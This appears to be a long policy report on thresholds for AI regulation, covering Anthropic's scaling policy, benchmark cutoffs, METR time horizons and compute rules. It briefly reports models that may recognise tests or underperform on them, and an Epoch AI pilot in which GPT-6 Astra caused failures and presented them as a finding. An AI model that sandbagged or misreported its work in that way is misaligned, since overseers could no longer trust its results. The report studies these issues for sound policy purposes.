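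A sudden gain in capability could also come from a new way of using an existing model. Anthropic's policy requires a fresh analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model, and otherwise a general Risk Report every three to six months. A technique discovered just after one report might not appear in Anthropic's published analysis until the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, among the limitations of its section on misaligned AI, the possibility of sudden change as models grow. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or underperform on tests, which would make test results less reliable.

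Anthropic does publish a number for part of its trigger on AI research. A model reaches that trigger if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score 85% on an internal test built from engineering problems that staff had solved. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. Outsiders can therefore see how far Anthropic thinks the model is from that part of the trigger, which they cannot do for CB-2.

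The part about the pace of progress is more contentious. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the trigger, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. But Anthropic had specified in July that a constant overall pace does not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It argued that such a trend might continue without accelerating, but conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

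### The cost and reach of the safeguards

If safeguards had no drawbacks, a company could apply them to every model and stop arguing about triggers. Since June 2026, Anthropic has partly done this by putting wider biology filters, similar to those it plans for CB-2, on public models that it places below that threshold. When the filters on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, detect a risky request in one of the company's apps, they pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the filters would catch some harmless requests.

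Much of this burden falls on biologists. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from the toxic parts of a snake venom. A request to study how a toxin makes blood pressure crash could come from a drug company or from a poisoner, and a determined attacker will try to sound like the drug company. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company therefore offers vetted organisations the same model with looser filters, under the name Mythos. The trigger's effect then depends less on what the public can do with the model than on which organisations Anthropic trusts.

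A company can also judge the trigger correctly and still fail to apply the safeguards everywhere. Anthropic first released a model with biology filters in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations between the company's models and its contractors until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August Risk Report. The gap lasted eleven months, longer than the company took to go from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6.

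### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The triggers for novices concern what people could do in a laboratory, but many of the tests require only a written answer. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) gave expert virologists questions about practical problems in their own areas of expertise. The experts averaged 22%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. Anthropic uses this test as evidence about CB-1, but the scores don't show whether a novice with o3 would do better in the laboratory than an expert.

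*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how much AI helped 153 novices in a real laboratory with tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. About half were randomly assigned to use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

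The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The models may therefore have helped somewhat or not at all, and the trial gives little reason to think they made novices several times more successful.

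So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the full set of tasks. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The trial also did not test whether AI helps experts, who are closer to the people CB-2 is about. The models it used are now well over a year old, so the result is weak evidence about Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2.

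The trial is better evidence about the period when Anthropic first applied ASL-3. The gain in written plans that worried the company in May 2025 probably overstated how much its models could help a novice in practice. The precaution was still sensible, since Anthropic had to decide before anyone could know this. But a company that relies on written tests may raise alarms for years before the danger arrives, and its staff and customers may start to discount them. Repeating the trial with current models would be slow and expensive, but it would show much more directly whether CB-1 has been worth applying.

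### Anthropic's change to its pause commitments

In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model that reached a trigger unless the company had put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on all the leading developers. It argues that if one paused while the others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

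The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend filters at least as strong as those of ASL-3 to more uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise governments on them. Its recommendation for the industry, which it does not commit to meeting alone, is much more demanding. Every developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get past the safeguards or misuse a stolen model. This would probably require security that could withstand most operations by the world's leading hacking organisations.

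Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, or if every competitor that will soon match it has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. If even one close competitor lacks strong safety measures, neither commitment applies, and that is when a pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. Both commitments also cover only "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by the trigger for automated AI research. The commitments would not require Anthropic to delay a model that crossed CB-2 but not that trigger. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and in the current policy it promises to "strongly consider" doing so.

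Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had seen a draft, told TIME in February that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Under the old policy, a particular ability could halt development. Without such a trigger, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement in November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and that the organisers cited the dropped commitment among their reasons. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so the statement is poor evidence of how many object to this particular change.

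Anthropic's strongest argument is that pausing alone might well do little for public safety if several rivals were close behind. But the promise to pause also gave Anthropic a strong reason to get its filters ready before it reached a trigger, as it did for Opus 4. Anthropic counts this pressure among the policy's past successes and hopes to recreate it with a published list of safety goals, against which it will grade its own progress. Missing one of these goals would embarrass the company, whereas missing a deadline under the old policy could have delayed a product.

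Every other leading developer can make the same argument equally well by pointing to the rest. Anthropic responds that outside bodies should eventually decide which safety arguments are good enough, ideally through regulation that covers everyone. SB 53 already requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but Anthropic complies with that law through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and can change it with its board's approval.

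## Benchmark scores as cutoffs

Most capability triggers contain no number, and each company decides when its model has met them. A regulator who wanted a firmer trigger could use a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and impose extra duties on any model that scores above a cutoff. A score is closer to the target than a count of training operations because it comes from the finished model. An outsider with access to the model can also check the score.

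As of December 2026, the AI laws of the EU, California and New York set no cutoffs based on benchmark scores. The EU AI Act leaves the most room for one. Article 51 refers to "indicators and benchmarks" as tools for identifying high-impact capabilities, and Annex XIII includes benchmark results among the criteria that the Commission considers when it designates a model. Under Recital 111, benchmarks should supplement the compute threshold and be strong predictors of capability and risk, and the Commission has the power to add them.

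### A proposed European formula

The Commission's Joint Research Centre published a detailed proposal for such a cutoff in October 2025, as one of six studies by outside experts. The Centre expects the studies to inform policy, but they do not represent the Commission's position (Joint Research Centre, 2025). *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) collects the scores of more than 30 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question; HumanEval, a set of short programming problems; GPQA Diamond; and the hardest level of MATH.

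They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most, and interpreted that sum as general capability:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

The score uses each benchmark result as a fraction, so a model with four perfect results would score 4.90. GPT-4o, cited as an example of a borderline model, scores 0.99.

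Suppose a model gets 70% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on GPQA Diamond, 50% on MATH and 85% on HumanEval. Its score is 1.04, just above the cutoff. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and three more wrong answers would lower its score below 0.99. A company could arrange that deliberately, but it could also happen by chance when somebody repeats the test.

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect that companies will be reluctant to fail on purpose because customers look at the same benchmarks, so a low score would hurt a company's reputation. They would forbid training on the test questions, and if a regulator got much better results with the company's stated method, the regulator's score would count. These measures should work against a large, obvious drop in performance, but they would do little to stop a company from getting three answers wrong on purpose.

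To keep costs down, the proposal exempts weak models early. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and the proposal sets similar floors of 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH. Models that pass these floors would also take two benchmarks that cost more to run, in which they write software or build machine-learning systems. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the percentages as illustrative and recommend revising the benchmarks and the cutoff every six months.

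### From near zero to the ceiling

Six months, though short for legislation, is a substantial part of a benchmark's useful life. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) traces scores on MMLU, the older exam on which MMLU-Pro is based. When researchers published MMLU in 2020, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. AI companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results.

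Scores have risen faster on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions across many academic subjects. Phan and colleagues, who created the exam, reported a best score of 8% on the full set in early 2025. Lee gives a higher starting figure of 13.4%, for OpenAI's o3-mini, and puts the leading model at 44.7% in April 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. Tool use may account for some of the increase since April. A cutoff of 40% would have covered no model when the exam came out, and less than two years later the best model scored 34 points above it.

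Errors in a benchmark are a bigger problem when nobody knows how many there are. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software projects and checks its fixes with tests the model cannot see. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems and removed the bad ones. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the cause was the models or the problems.

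OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found that 59.4% of them had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a perfect programmer. One hidden test required a specific function name that was not in the problem description. These roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers should score at most about 84%.

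But some of the answers were in the models' training data. The problems come from public code that many developers use for training, and this overlap between test and training data is called contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems, and all three reproduced details of some original descriptions or repairs. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of these recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter the hidden tests required. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting the scores.

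Hobbhahn and colleagues had proposed SWE-bench Verified four months earlier as one of two additional benchmarks. Their rule for retiring benchmarks would not have removed it. The rule counts a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the ceiling, which the regulator may lower to allow for errors. The best model's score of 80.9% was still 3.1 points below even the lowered ceiling of 84%.

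OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Scores can still exceed 70% because some faults make a task easier. For 9.4% of the tasks, the main fault reviewers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. A regulator therefore cannot correct for broken tasks simply by lowering the maximum score it assumes is possible.

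Other benchmarks have problems too. Epoch AI now reviews benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in its latest batch, it could verify one, judged three flawed and had too little information about four.

New benchmarks start the cycle again. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of difficult professional tasks in November, and the best model scored just 12% on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. The ExploitBench score is a bigger problem for a safety rule than the FrontierMath score, because a model much better at hacking would also score 100%.

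### METR's time horizon

METR tried to get round the problem of comparing easy tests with hard ones by measuring difficulty in human working time. It pays skilled programmers to complete tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task on which it should succeed half the time. The fitted curve has the form

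p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where p is the probability of success, t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With an illustrative b of 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do. The model may finish the task much faster than a person would, and it may not be able to work unattended for as long as the horizon. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check. The table gives the estimates Lee cites.

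| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to eight or 20 hours. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it was running out of them. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated". According to a March note by METR (2026), the suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

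METR's widening intervals show that its measure is reaching its limit, whereas MMLU scores bunch together just below the ceiling and can look precise. But a regulator with a cutoff at 24 hours would still have been unable to tell which models were over it.

Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to try it. METR published a new version of its task suite on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in its full title. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite now includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement.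 For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

Hours are an uneven measure of difficulty even within the old range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks taking people about 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

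The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. But if METR's programmers were systematically faster or slower than others by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A model measured at eight hours could then have a true horizon of 3.5 or 18 hours. With horizons doubling every four months, that is an error of about five months in either direction. METR's chart is therefore good evidence of how fast models are improving, but a cutoff depends on the length of a model's horizon, which is less certain.

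### Joining many tests into an index

Another way to deal with saturation is to put many tests on one scale, so that harder tests can take over from easier ones. The method comes from educational testing and is called item response theory. Its basic assumption is that the probability of success depends on ability minus difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (m − d))),

which is the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used, with m for ability, d for difficulty and a for steepness. METR's curve is a special case in which the logarithm of human time serves as the difficulty. Solving for ability gives

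m = d + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a.

Suppose two tests both have an a of 4, with difficulties of 1 and 2. Model A takes only the easier test and scores 88%, and Model B takes only the harder one and scores 27%:

A: m = 1 + ln(0.88 / 0.12) / 4 ≈ 1.50

B: m = 2 + ln(0.27 / 0.73) / 4 ≈ 1.75.

Model B is the stronger model, although its raw score is 61 points lower. It would have scored about 95% on the easier test.

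Nobody knows the tests' difficulties in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the models' abilities. This is possible because many models have taken several of the same tests. A regulator could use such a scale to retire a saturated test without setting a new cutoff. The formula also shows why saturated tests should count for little. In this example, a score increase from 50% to 51% raises the estimate of m by 0.01, while an increase from 97% to 98% raises it by 0.10, so a few wrongly marked answers near the ceiling can make a model look much stronger or weaker.

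Epoch AI's capability index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places other models relative to them. A cutoff of 150 would have covered only GPT-5 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. By late 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page ranked GPT-5 Pro, at 151, 65th among 242 models, so the 64 models above it would also have met the cutoff. If a model at 150 was dangerous in 2025, all of these models may deserve scrutiny, but a regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models would have to keep raising the cutoff.

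A model can also cross a cutoff without changing. In an earlier table from Epoch AI, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and GPT-5.2 scored 152. The later page has Gemini 3 Pro at 153 and GPT-5.2 at 155, because new results changed the estimates. Under a cutoff of 153.5, the two models would have swapped sides.

The uncertainty is greater for weaker models. Epoch AI's earlier table put Microsoft's phi-4 at 130.8, with an interval from 121.8 to 133.0, and the first version of GPT-4o at 128.3, with an interval from 117.9 to 130.6. If the regulator set the cutoff at GPT-4o's score, nobody could confidently say whether phi-4 was above or below it. A law would have to specify whether the central estimate or one end of the interval counts.

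An index also reduces a model's abilities to one number. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable scored higher, 167 to 164. For a law about cyberattacks, the software engineering scores might matter more. An index can reflect gains from reinforcement learning that pretraining loss does not, as the scores of GPT-4o and o1 showed, but a regulator still has to choose which abilities to include.

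### Equal scores, unequal work

In October 2026, Epoch AI also tested models on its own employees' work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) gave six models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and applied the standards they would apply to a colleague. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Employees would have had to reject or revise every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

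In the next round, Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65% when people marked their work by hand, although the two roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index. Neither met the employee standard on any task. A cutoff based on the index would have treated the two models as equals despite the 17-point gap.

This does not establish that Fable is better at work in general, because the October round had only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but judged it poor at software engineering. The ranking of models depends on the type of work, and using more realistic tasks does not remove that problem.

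Hand marking is also slow, and models cannot easily take it over. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. The tasks also change as models improve. Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt. That is sensible for a study of what remains difficult, but it makes the average score harder to use as a fixed cutoff.

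### What a score can settle

A benchmark cutoff can rank models roughly and flag strong ones for a closer look, including those trained with too little compute to cross the EU threshold. If contamination caused a false alarm, the company would then face only a further test. Another study, by the Joint Research Centre (2025), recommends using a capability threshold this way and reserving the most rigorous and expensive safety tests for models that exceed it or that companies intend for high-risk uses. The regulator would still need compute or some other early sign for models in training, because a benchmark can't be run until there is a model to test.

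A low benchmark score does not prove that a model is safe. None of the six benchmarks in the proposed European basket tests whether a model can evade oversight or plan an attack, so a regulator would have to infer those abilities from its scores in science, mathematics and programming. Some risks also hardly depend on capability. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* considers harms such as bias, which can become systemic because so many people use a model.

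Testing for the dangerous ability itself would help, but failures are weaker evidence than successes. A model that succeeds once has shown that it can do the task. If it fails all of 300 varied tasks, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 1%, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts at a 1% chance each, and could recognise a success, would get at least one with a probability of

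1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Most benchmarks have too many faulty tasks to support even the 1% figure. METR (2026) estimated that measuring the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. OpenAI's audits found faults in at least 16% of the problems in one widely used coding benchmark and about 30% of those in its replacement.

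## Designing thresholds that fail gradually

Compute, loss and benchmark scores all fail as proxies in known ways, and no perfect replacement exists. But lawmakers can choose what happens when a proxy fails. Engineers say a system "degrades gracefully" if it works a little worse after a part fails, instead of stopping. A threshold degrades gracefully if a slightly worse proxy causes only slightly more error, and if somebody would notice the error.

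Lawmakers can test a draft rule for this. Suppose they want to cover every model at least as strong as one trained with 10^25 operations today, and developers train 20 models a year in each tenfold range of compute. If efficiency triples, models trained with as little as 3.3 × 10^24 operations become strong enough to matter, and a fixed threshold misses

20 × log₁₀ 3 ≈ 9.5

of them a year. A 10% gain in efficiency adds only 0.8. So even a fixed threshold fails gradually while models are spread evenly, but it fails suddenly when they cluster. If six companies have each stopped at 9 × 10^24 operations to stay below the threshold, a 12% gain in efficiency makes all six models strong enough to matter at about the same time, and none of them has any of the extra duties.

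A threshold may fail without anyone noticing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may achieve little if each company decides alone whether it is covered, as happened with an earlier New York rule on AI. A regulator could gauge the problem by testing a random sample of models below the threshold. If 10% of them are strong enough to matter, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of including at least one.

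### Graded duties

A law can spread its duties over several thresholds. A developer might file a short notice at the lowest threshold, publish test results at a higher one and admit outside auditors at the highest. New York's amended RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California in having two levels, the higher one for revenue above $500 million.

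Proposals for international agreements often have two compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals, four of which give numbers. Three of the four would require a licence or monitoring above a lower threshold and ban training above a higher one. Two set these thresholds at 10^25 and 10^27 operations, and the strictest sets them at 10^22 and 10^24.

Suppose a law divides its duties into four equal parts, each with its own threshold. If models are spread evenly, a threefold gain in efficiency lets about 9.5 models fall below each threshold, but each model becomes exempt from only a quarter of the duties. The total shortfall is 4 × 9.5 × ¼, or 9.5 models' worth of duties, the same as with a single threshold. Grading therefore divides the error into smaller steps without reducing the total. It still helps if the lightest duties provide much of the benefit, as does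 a duty to notify the regulator that a model exists. Models clustered just below one threshold also remain subject to the duties from lower thresholds.

The effect on bunching is similar. In the earlier example, a company would shrink its training run to avoid a cost of $10 million if it had planned to exceed the threshold by up to 26%. If each of four thresholds costs $2.5 million to cross, only companies that had planned to exceed one by up to about 6% will shrink their runs, and each avoids a quarter of the duties by doing so.

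Lawmakers then have to choose four numbers with no more evidence than they had for one. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), which proposes three levels of duties for technology that infers people's mental states, concedes that its thresholds are "provisional legal design, not validated measurements" and that two or four levels might work better in practice. Grading also achieves little if the most important duty, such as independent testing, applies only at the top level.

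### A presumption that both sides can challenge

In the EU, a company can rebut the presumption if the threshold wrongly covers its model, and the Commission can designate models that the threshold misses.

Rebuttal should become easier as a model falls behind. Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A company that trained the equivalent of GPT-4 today would have a good case, but it would struggle to make that case before training. Erben and colleagues want companies to notify the regulator at that stage, when there is no model to test and a company could argue only from the model's planned design and from similar models.

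A company has every reason to tell officials when the threshold catches it by mistake but no reason to when the threshold misses it, so officials need their own information about models below the threshold. In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must record the compute used to train it and show the AI Office the record on request. Officials can also consider how widely businesses use a model, and the Act's criteria mention 10,000 registered business users. That helps them find popular models, but not a little-used one that is good at designing pathogens.

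Designation also takes staff. If officials can examine only 30 of 100 models below the threshold and choose them at random, they will find about 30% of the dangerous ones. They would do better to start with models that score unusually well for their reported compute.

### Several measures joined by "or"

A rule can apply to any model that crosses either a compute threshold or a benchmark cutoff. If each measure misses 30% of dangerous models and the misses are independent, the rule misses 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

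Misses usually have some causes in common, which makes the combination less effective. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two miss rates, and ρ for the correlation between the misses. The share that escapes both is

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂)).

With both rates at 30% and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. With a correlation of 1 it is 30%, and the second measure adds nothing.

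Training compute and training cost would be a poor pair of measures, because a distilled model can be low on both. Compute and test scores share fewer weaknesses, since a distilled model may still score well, but both could miss a small model trained only on biology. Laws that use the same measure also fail together. Maldonado notes that Illinois and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, have adopted the same 10^26 threshold as California and New York, so a model below it falls outside all four.

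Each added measure also brings false alarms. If two measures each independently flag 10% of harmless models, at least one of them will flag 19%. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that thresholds based on both compute and test results could still improve on either alone, but notes that policymakers have seriously considered few such options.

Joining measures with "and" has the opposite effect, as Nvidia showed when it slowed its chips' links to escape the 2022 export rule. The first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also joined its compute threshold to a cost test of $100 million, measured at cloud prices when training began. At the speed Meta reported for Llama, 10^26 operations take about 70 million hours on H100 chips. At an illustrative $2 an hour, the run costs $140 million and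 the law covers it, but at $1 an hour it costs $70 million and an identical model is exempt. Cheaper computing would therefore have raised the number of operations needed for the law to apply, while better algorithms were increasing what developers could achieve with each operation. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 removed the cost test.

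A rule can also give one stage of training its own limit. The strictest proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban post-training above 10^23 operations, a tenth of its limit for total training compute. A separate limit makes sense if an operation of reinforcement learning adds more capability than an operation of pretraining.

### Thresholds that move

Lawmakers can write the expected drift into the rule. The table shows a threshold that starts at 10^26 operations and falls to a third of its value each year. The last column gives the cost of a run at the threshold, again at Meta's reported speed and $2 an hour.

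| Years after adoption | Threshold (operations) | Cost of a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | $140 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $47 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $16 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $1.7 million |

After two years the American threshold would be close to the European one, and after three it would cover DeepSeek-R1. By the fourth year a well-funded university laboratory could cross it. The schedule also depends on a growth rate that researchers disagree about. After two years, the threshold would be 2.25 times too low if efficiency doubles each year, and 11 times too high if it grows tenfold each year.

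*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a set level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed, instead of relying on a forecast. For example, if a new model matched an older one trained with 10^26 operations but used only 4 × 10^25, regulators might lower the threshold to 4 × 10^25. Regulators would measure performance with broad tests of capability. Because such tests are imprecise, Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin. This method avoids guessing the growth rate, but regulators can react only after somebody has trained and tested the more efficient model.

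A threshold that keeps falling eventually covers ordinary work. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for harmful campaigns with the compute that businesses and universities use. A single academic experiment can use as much compute as generating hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, so no compute threshold could stop such a campaign without also restricting the experiment. Erben and colleagues would lower a threshold only as a last resort, partly because a lower one would cover many old models.

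A regulator that wants to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models could use a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect a stable number of models to cross that threshold each year, though their 90% interval for that number runs from 6 to 35. A stable number would let the regulator plan its staffing, and small developers would stay exempt unless they caught up with the largest.

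A relative threshold rises as the largest training runs grow. If the largest run takes 5 × 10^26 operations, a threshold set at a tenth of that is 5 × 10^25. If the largest run grows fivefold in a year, the threshold rises to 2.5 × 10^26, and a developer who trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is exempt, even though a weaker model had to be tested the year before. A relative threshold therefore suits a regulator who wants to learn early what the newest models can do, but not one who wants to control a fixed dangerous ability.

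A single company could also shift the threshold for everybody. If the leader announced a run of 10^28 operations, a rival at 9 × 10^26 would fall below the new threshold of 10^27. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies might time their disclosures to influence such a threshold, and that other developers would find it hard to plan. They suggest following the general trend among frontier models, which no one company can move as far. A regulator could also base the threshold on the fifth-largest run instead of the largest.

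### Safety margins

A regulator who reviews a threshold only once in a while can set it low enough to allow for drift in the meantime. Suppose efficiency grows threefold a year and two ways of estimating compute differ by a factor of 1.4. To catch every model as strong as a 10^25 model of today until a review in six months, the regulator would set the threshold at

10^25 / (√3 × 1.4) ≈ 4.1 × 10^24.

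With only one review a year, the threshold would have to be 10^25 / (3 × 1.4), or 2.4 × 10^24. If developers train 20 models a year in each tenfold range, the six-month margin brings about 8 extra models a year under the rule and the twelve-month margin about 12, so slow reviews burden companies even when the rule works.

Erben and colleagues apply a margin in the other direction because they want the threshold to follow the largest models. They would allow for a doubling of training compute over six months.

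Regulators can also build in a margin of time. Erben and colleagues propose that a company notify the regulator when it commits its chips, usually three to four weeks before training, send more details when training ends, and report again when the model is final. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes letting a compute threshold trigger audits or other risk assessments before training starts. An early notice gives officials time to prepare tests, but they cannot learn from it what the model will be able to do.

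A margin works only if people remember what it is for. Most models that cross an early threshold will turn out to be harmless, and companies may cite them as proof that the threshold is too low.

### Tests on the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) would regulate large AI developers instead of using models as the trigger. Its sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The paper mentions spending on compute as an alternative. Either measure could be combined with others, so that the law applies when any one of them is met or only when all are.

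Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a medicine rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise whole banks and give extra scrutiny to those with at least $250 billion in assets. They argue that AI is more like banking, because its risks depend on how a company tests, guards and uses its models.

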